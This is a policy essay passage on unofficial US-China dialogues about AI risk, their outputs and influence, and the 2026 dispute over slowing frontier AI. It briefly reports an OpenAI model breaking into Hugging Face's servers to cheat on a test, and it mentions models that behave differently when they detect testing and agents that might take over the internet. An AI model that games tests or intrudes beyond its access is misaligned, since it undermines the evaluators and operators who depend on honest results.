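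China's shift on loss of control is easier to document. Chinese officials reportedly dismissed the subject at Geneva in 2024, but by 2026 Xi was raising it himself. Unofficial visitors kept pressing the point in between. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three American experts travelled to China to make the case two weeks before the Beijing summit. The Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements were well placed to pass on the warnings in them. But Xi's statement in Shenzhen that AI should "always" remain under human control closely matches norms that Xue's advisory body published before IDAIS existed. If Xue's circle influenced Xi, it may have done so through China's own advisory system, with the foreign dialogues adding support for a view the circle already held.

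## What unofficial participants can and cannot deliver

Nobody can confidently trace the agreements of 2024 and 2026 to an unofficial dialogue. Whatever their influence on governments, participants also produce definitions and draft wording, and make personal contacts. The main dialogues differ considerably in who attends and how much is made public.

| Dialogue | Who takes part | Main subject | Output | Documented link to governments |
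|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua, since 2019 | Former officials, retired officers, scholars | Military AI, later also frontier AI | Separate glossaries, articles and notices | Official observers; summary reports to government departments |
| INHR and CNAS, since about 2018 | Retired officers, diplomats and specialists from 13 countries | Testing military AI; AI and biological weapons | Model practices and recommendations | American members briefed Pentagon officials |
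| IDAIS, since 2023 | Scientists, some former officials and executives | Loss of control; misuse since 2026 | Signed statements | Scientists presented statements to senior Chinese officials |
| Geneva company meetings, 2023 | American and Canadian AI companies, Chinese state-backed institutions | Misuse and threats to society | No public text | Governments knew of the meetings |
| CPIFA with Mundie and Summers, 2024–25 | Former officials, scholars, business leaders | Risks in AI governance | Short Chinese notices | None known |
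| National Committee, since 2019 | Former officials, companies, scholars | Digital trade and chips, later AI safety | A joint text after each round | Hosts send the texts to agencies in both countries |

The people who know most about frontier models, those from the AI companies that met Chinese experts in Geneva, have published least.

The table is incomplete. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) cites a Concordia AI count of eight unofficial or semi-official US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024. Only two of them focused on frontier AI.

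### Why military AI came first

Timing explains part of this imbalance. In 2019 both armed forces were already buying AI, while a system that escaped its operators' control was still hypothetical. Both countries also had retired officers, arms control specialists and international lawyers who were used to such meetings and had texts to compare, such as the laws of war and the Pentagon's directive. They had much less to work with on loss of control. As late as 2025, a Chinese military lawyer found no established Chinese definition of the term.

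Military accidents are also an obvious subject for the two rivals to discuss, because an American drone that accidentally hits a Chinese ship is immediately a problem for both countries, while a model that behaves dangerously in a Californian laboratory looks like a domestic matter until it escapes. For about 15 months after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the two armed forces were barely talking to each other, so retired officers provided contact that was otherwise mostly missing.

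Many Chinese experts also distrusted talk of loss of control. Karman Lucero, a China specialist at Yale Law School, described their view in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* a few months after the Geneva talks. They thought the risks were abstract or distant, while American export controls were already hurting Chinese companies, and some suspected that talk of AI safety was a gambit to lock China into second place. Two years later, NPR found that priorities still differed, with Americans worried about hacking and loss of control, and the Chinese about the stability of their political system and making their own hardware.

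### What a comparison of policy documents found

One way to find promising topics for dialogue is to compare what each country has written. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations and think tank reports to learn how each country describes its priorities at home.

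The researchers labeled 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or the method of governing AI that each discussed. They graded the overlap between the two countries on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that the two countries mostly understood or stressed different things. Two researchers graded each subject separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

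| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users can't see how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing, including simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
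| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers the subjects that matter most to the dialogues, and the moderate grade hides a lot of variation. Both countries worried about theft of model weights and about AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. But a Chinese state-linked institute's tests grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a model shouldn't produce, while American officials asked how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A model that gives a dangerous recipe available in any library might therefore fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. The researchers found some concern in the Chinese documents about systems that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but far more in the American documents.

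They recommended that governments discuss testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping advanced AI from non-state actors, and that standards bodies handle the reliability of commercial products. They suggested that unofficial dialogues discuss newer ideas, such as registering powerful models, setting thresholds for computing power, and using AI to make other AI systems safer.

The study's American sample is narrow. Nine executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Trump revoked the most important one, Biden's 2023 order on AI, before the study came out. The list of risks also has no category for military AI, the subject that unofficial participants have discussed longest.

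Any study of documents has other limits. Published rules don't show how strictly officials enforce them or what leaders think in private. Governments also change their minds. Nobody reading Chinese documents in June 2024 would have predicted the Biden-Xi nuclear statement that November, because China's armed forces had made no comparable pledge. Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledge that the areas of common ground are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable.

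### Whether Chinese participants can speak freely

Critics of Track II often suspect that Chinese participants merely repeat their government's positions. Lucero gives this suspicion some support, writing that few Chinese experts or executives have dared to contradict national policy since Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022. He adds that they still argue with each other constantly in private.

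Chinese participants in the dialogues seem to have had some room to go beyond official policy, especially on questions Beijing had not yet settled. Some signed the IDAIS red lines shortly before their government's delegation reportedly dismissed the worries behind them in Geneva. Others have asked for more human control over weapons than Beijing does, or accepted on-site audits of Chinese chip buyers.

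There is little evidence for the usual reply to the critics, that people close to a government can also carry messages to it. Tsinghua says it sent summaries to government departments, but does not say that anyone acted on them. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, puts more weight on official talks because they come with a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Without that approval, a message may reach an official who has no authority to act on it.

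### Who stays away

Camp and Bachman share Xu and Sun's concern that too few technical and industry experts attend. They want America's national laboratories to help organise future dialogues, including a centre at Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory where they work. Its staff would understand the technology and know how to protect sensitive information. But Chinese participants might reasonably wonder whether the staff were speaking as scientists or for the US government.

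The shortage of engineers matters because some of the most useful questions are technical, and a retired ambassador can't help much with them. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, raised two such questions at a Brookings event in October 2026. He asked how to build sandboxes, or closed test environments, that would contain advanced models. He also wanted the two countries to compare ways of testing a model that behaves differently once it detects that it is being tested.

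Serving officers, like other officials, would probably arrive with instructions, but their absence still deprives a dialogue of current military knowledge. Lucero points out that no president will approve every use of a drone, so an agreement on autonomous weapons would depend on how each armed force carried it out. Retired officers know how their forces worked when they served, but that knowledge soon goes out of date.

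The lack of engineers is probably a more serious problem than the lack of officers. Governments can bring officers into official talks whenever they like, but engineers at rival companies have few other chances to discuss their work with each other. However, inviting engineers increases the risk of leaking capabilities.

### What each side can learn or advertise

Some Americans defend dialogue because it yields information about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu said official talks let Washington see where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. She warned that a country that shuts itself out loses the ability to understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

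That argument is honest, but it would give a Chinese official who read it good grounds for sending cautious people with little to tell. Americans have the same reason to be careful, and one American participant in the military talks assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on his team. No damaging leak from the dialogues has become public, but this is only mildly reassuring because successful spies keep their results secret.

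Propaganda seems a smaller worry. Lucero observes that both governments want the rest of the world to see them talking, and a friendly notice about a meeting of experts is easy to issue. Either government can use such notices to look responsible while refusing limits on its own forces. But few people outside the field read them, and most are too dull to make good propaganda. A joint statement would do more harm if it led people to believe wrongly that someone had dealt with a danger.

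### Claims of influence

Organisers need grants and participants like to think their time was well spent, so both have reasons to exaggerate what the talks achieve. Confident claims are common, though none of the main outcomes of 2024 or 2026 passes all four tests of transfer. Lucero writes that the main points from unofficial talks "usually inform policymaking processes in both countries", a strong claim about meetings whose results are mostly secret. The document study recommends building on IDAIS, among other dialogues. Its lead author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, so the recommendation isn't disinterested, though it may be right.

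Defenders can answer that officials value these talks for their deniability, so real influence would leave few traces. That could explain the lack of evidence in any single case, but it doesn't show that the talks usually work, because failed talks would also leave few traces.

Some participants make much more modest claims. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told NPR that such talks provide "a sort of road map" of the two sides' views and likely reactions, which is much easier to believe than Shanahan's claim about the nuclear statement.

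### Whether any dialogue has backed slowing frontier AI

The dialogues have produced many proposals for limiting how people use AI and for warning the other side of accidents. None of their public texts calls for slowing the development of frontier models. The IDAIS scientists have come closest, but under the tests, approvals and delayed releases they proposed, a company could still train its next model as fast as it liked, provided it passed the tests.

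By contrast, Kissinger and Allison rejected a pause, and the National Committee's participants warned against regulating too early. Zeng Yi signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause as an individual, not on behalf of a dialogue. MIRI lists his signature among the promising signals from China.

The dialogues' statements don't mention slowing or pausing AI development, partly because the most recent, the London statement, came out in April 2026, before American companies took up the idea. On 4 June Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In late July, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on a test, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help "pace" the industry, according to Euronews'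 *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the proposal that caused the row with China in a long essay on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Amodei wrote that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, and that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

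### How China received the proposal

Beijing responded within two days. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that American talk of control meant accepting "an order partly defined by American companies".

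Chinese experts mostly said the same. The experts Qi (2026) interviewed for the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* thought that Americans who wanted to slow AI down and Americans who didn't shared the aim of containing China. The Fudan University commentary had already noted in June that Anthropic made its earlier appeal days after reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars.

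The objections continued after Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said on 2 December that "development is paramount". He was speaking at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua helped to host. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal 2026) summarises his argument that regulators should make systems trustworthy rather than hold the technology back.

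Some of this is propaganda, but the complaint has substance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also denied China the computing power to work at the frontier. Chinese companies would probably not have agreed to a slowdown either, because they had almost caught up with their American competitors. According to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate cited by China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 percent on benchmarks in early October, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year.

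A government can reject a slowdown and still take the dangers of AI seriously. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an article on six main risks of AI the same weekend as Amodei's essay. One was a threat to the security of the political regime, which is not what most American safety researchers have in mind, but the minister also wanted China to more quickly build a system for managing AI risks.

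Washington was no keener. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to explore for themselves what both could accept, although unofficial experts might seem well placed to do this if politicians in each country refuse to slow down because of the other.

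Anthropic could have tested the idea privately through the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, in which one of its executives takes part. It is not publicly known whether he or anyone else raised it there. A private conversation probably wouldn't have changed Beijing's answer, but Amodei could have learned from it how his request would sound alongside a call for tighter chip controls.

### How far talks can go without governments

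Lucero is the most optimistic about what unofficial experts can do on their own. He expects politics to keep constraining the official dialogue, and thinks Track II can do "most of the heavy lifting" on specific problems. Kennedy disagrees. He thinks the talks can gain time and do preparatory work, but need some support from both governments. In September 2026 he saw a leadership vacuum and said that "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum".

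Lucero's own example supports Kennedy's position. He points to China's crackdown on factories making ingredients for fentanyl, where unofficial talks and police cooperation had begun to get results. But by his account, the unofficial talks came after Biden had raised the matter with Xi and the two governments had reached a political agreement, so the talks helped to carry out a decision that leaders had already made.

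Samm Sacks takes a position between the two. She found her own talks substantive, but thought the most useful step would be a simple public signal from both governments that they need to work together on AI safety, hacking and biological risks. She asks less of leaders than Kennedy seems to. The governments arguably gave that signal a week after her interview appeared, when they agreed to hold a dialogue.

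Experts also disagree about what the talks should cover. At the Brookings event in October, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model for AI. He thinks the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data that such negotiations require, so he would start with standards, principles and guidelines. Sheehan doesn't expect binding limits soon either, but he would start with technical exchanges that could improve safety practices without such limits. He said the best near-term result might be "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

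Lewis's approach works better for ordinary commercial products, where the document study found that both countries already want much the same thing, than for loss of control. Governments can sign a principle that humans should stay in charge without knowing how to keep them there, and in Lu Chuanying's experience with cybersecurity, vague norms mainly gave each side new grounds for accusing the other. Sheehan's exchanges would at least teach engineers something new, but they would need the people who have been hardest to recruit for the dialogues, and companies and governments would have to let those people attend.
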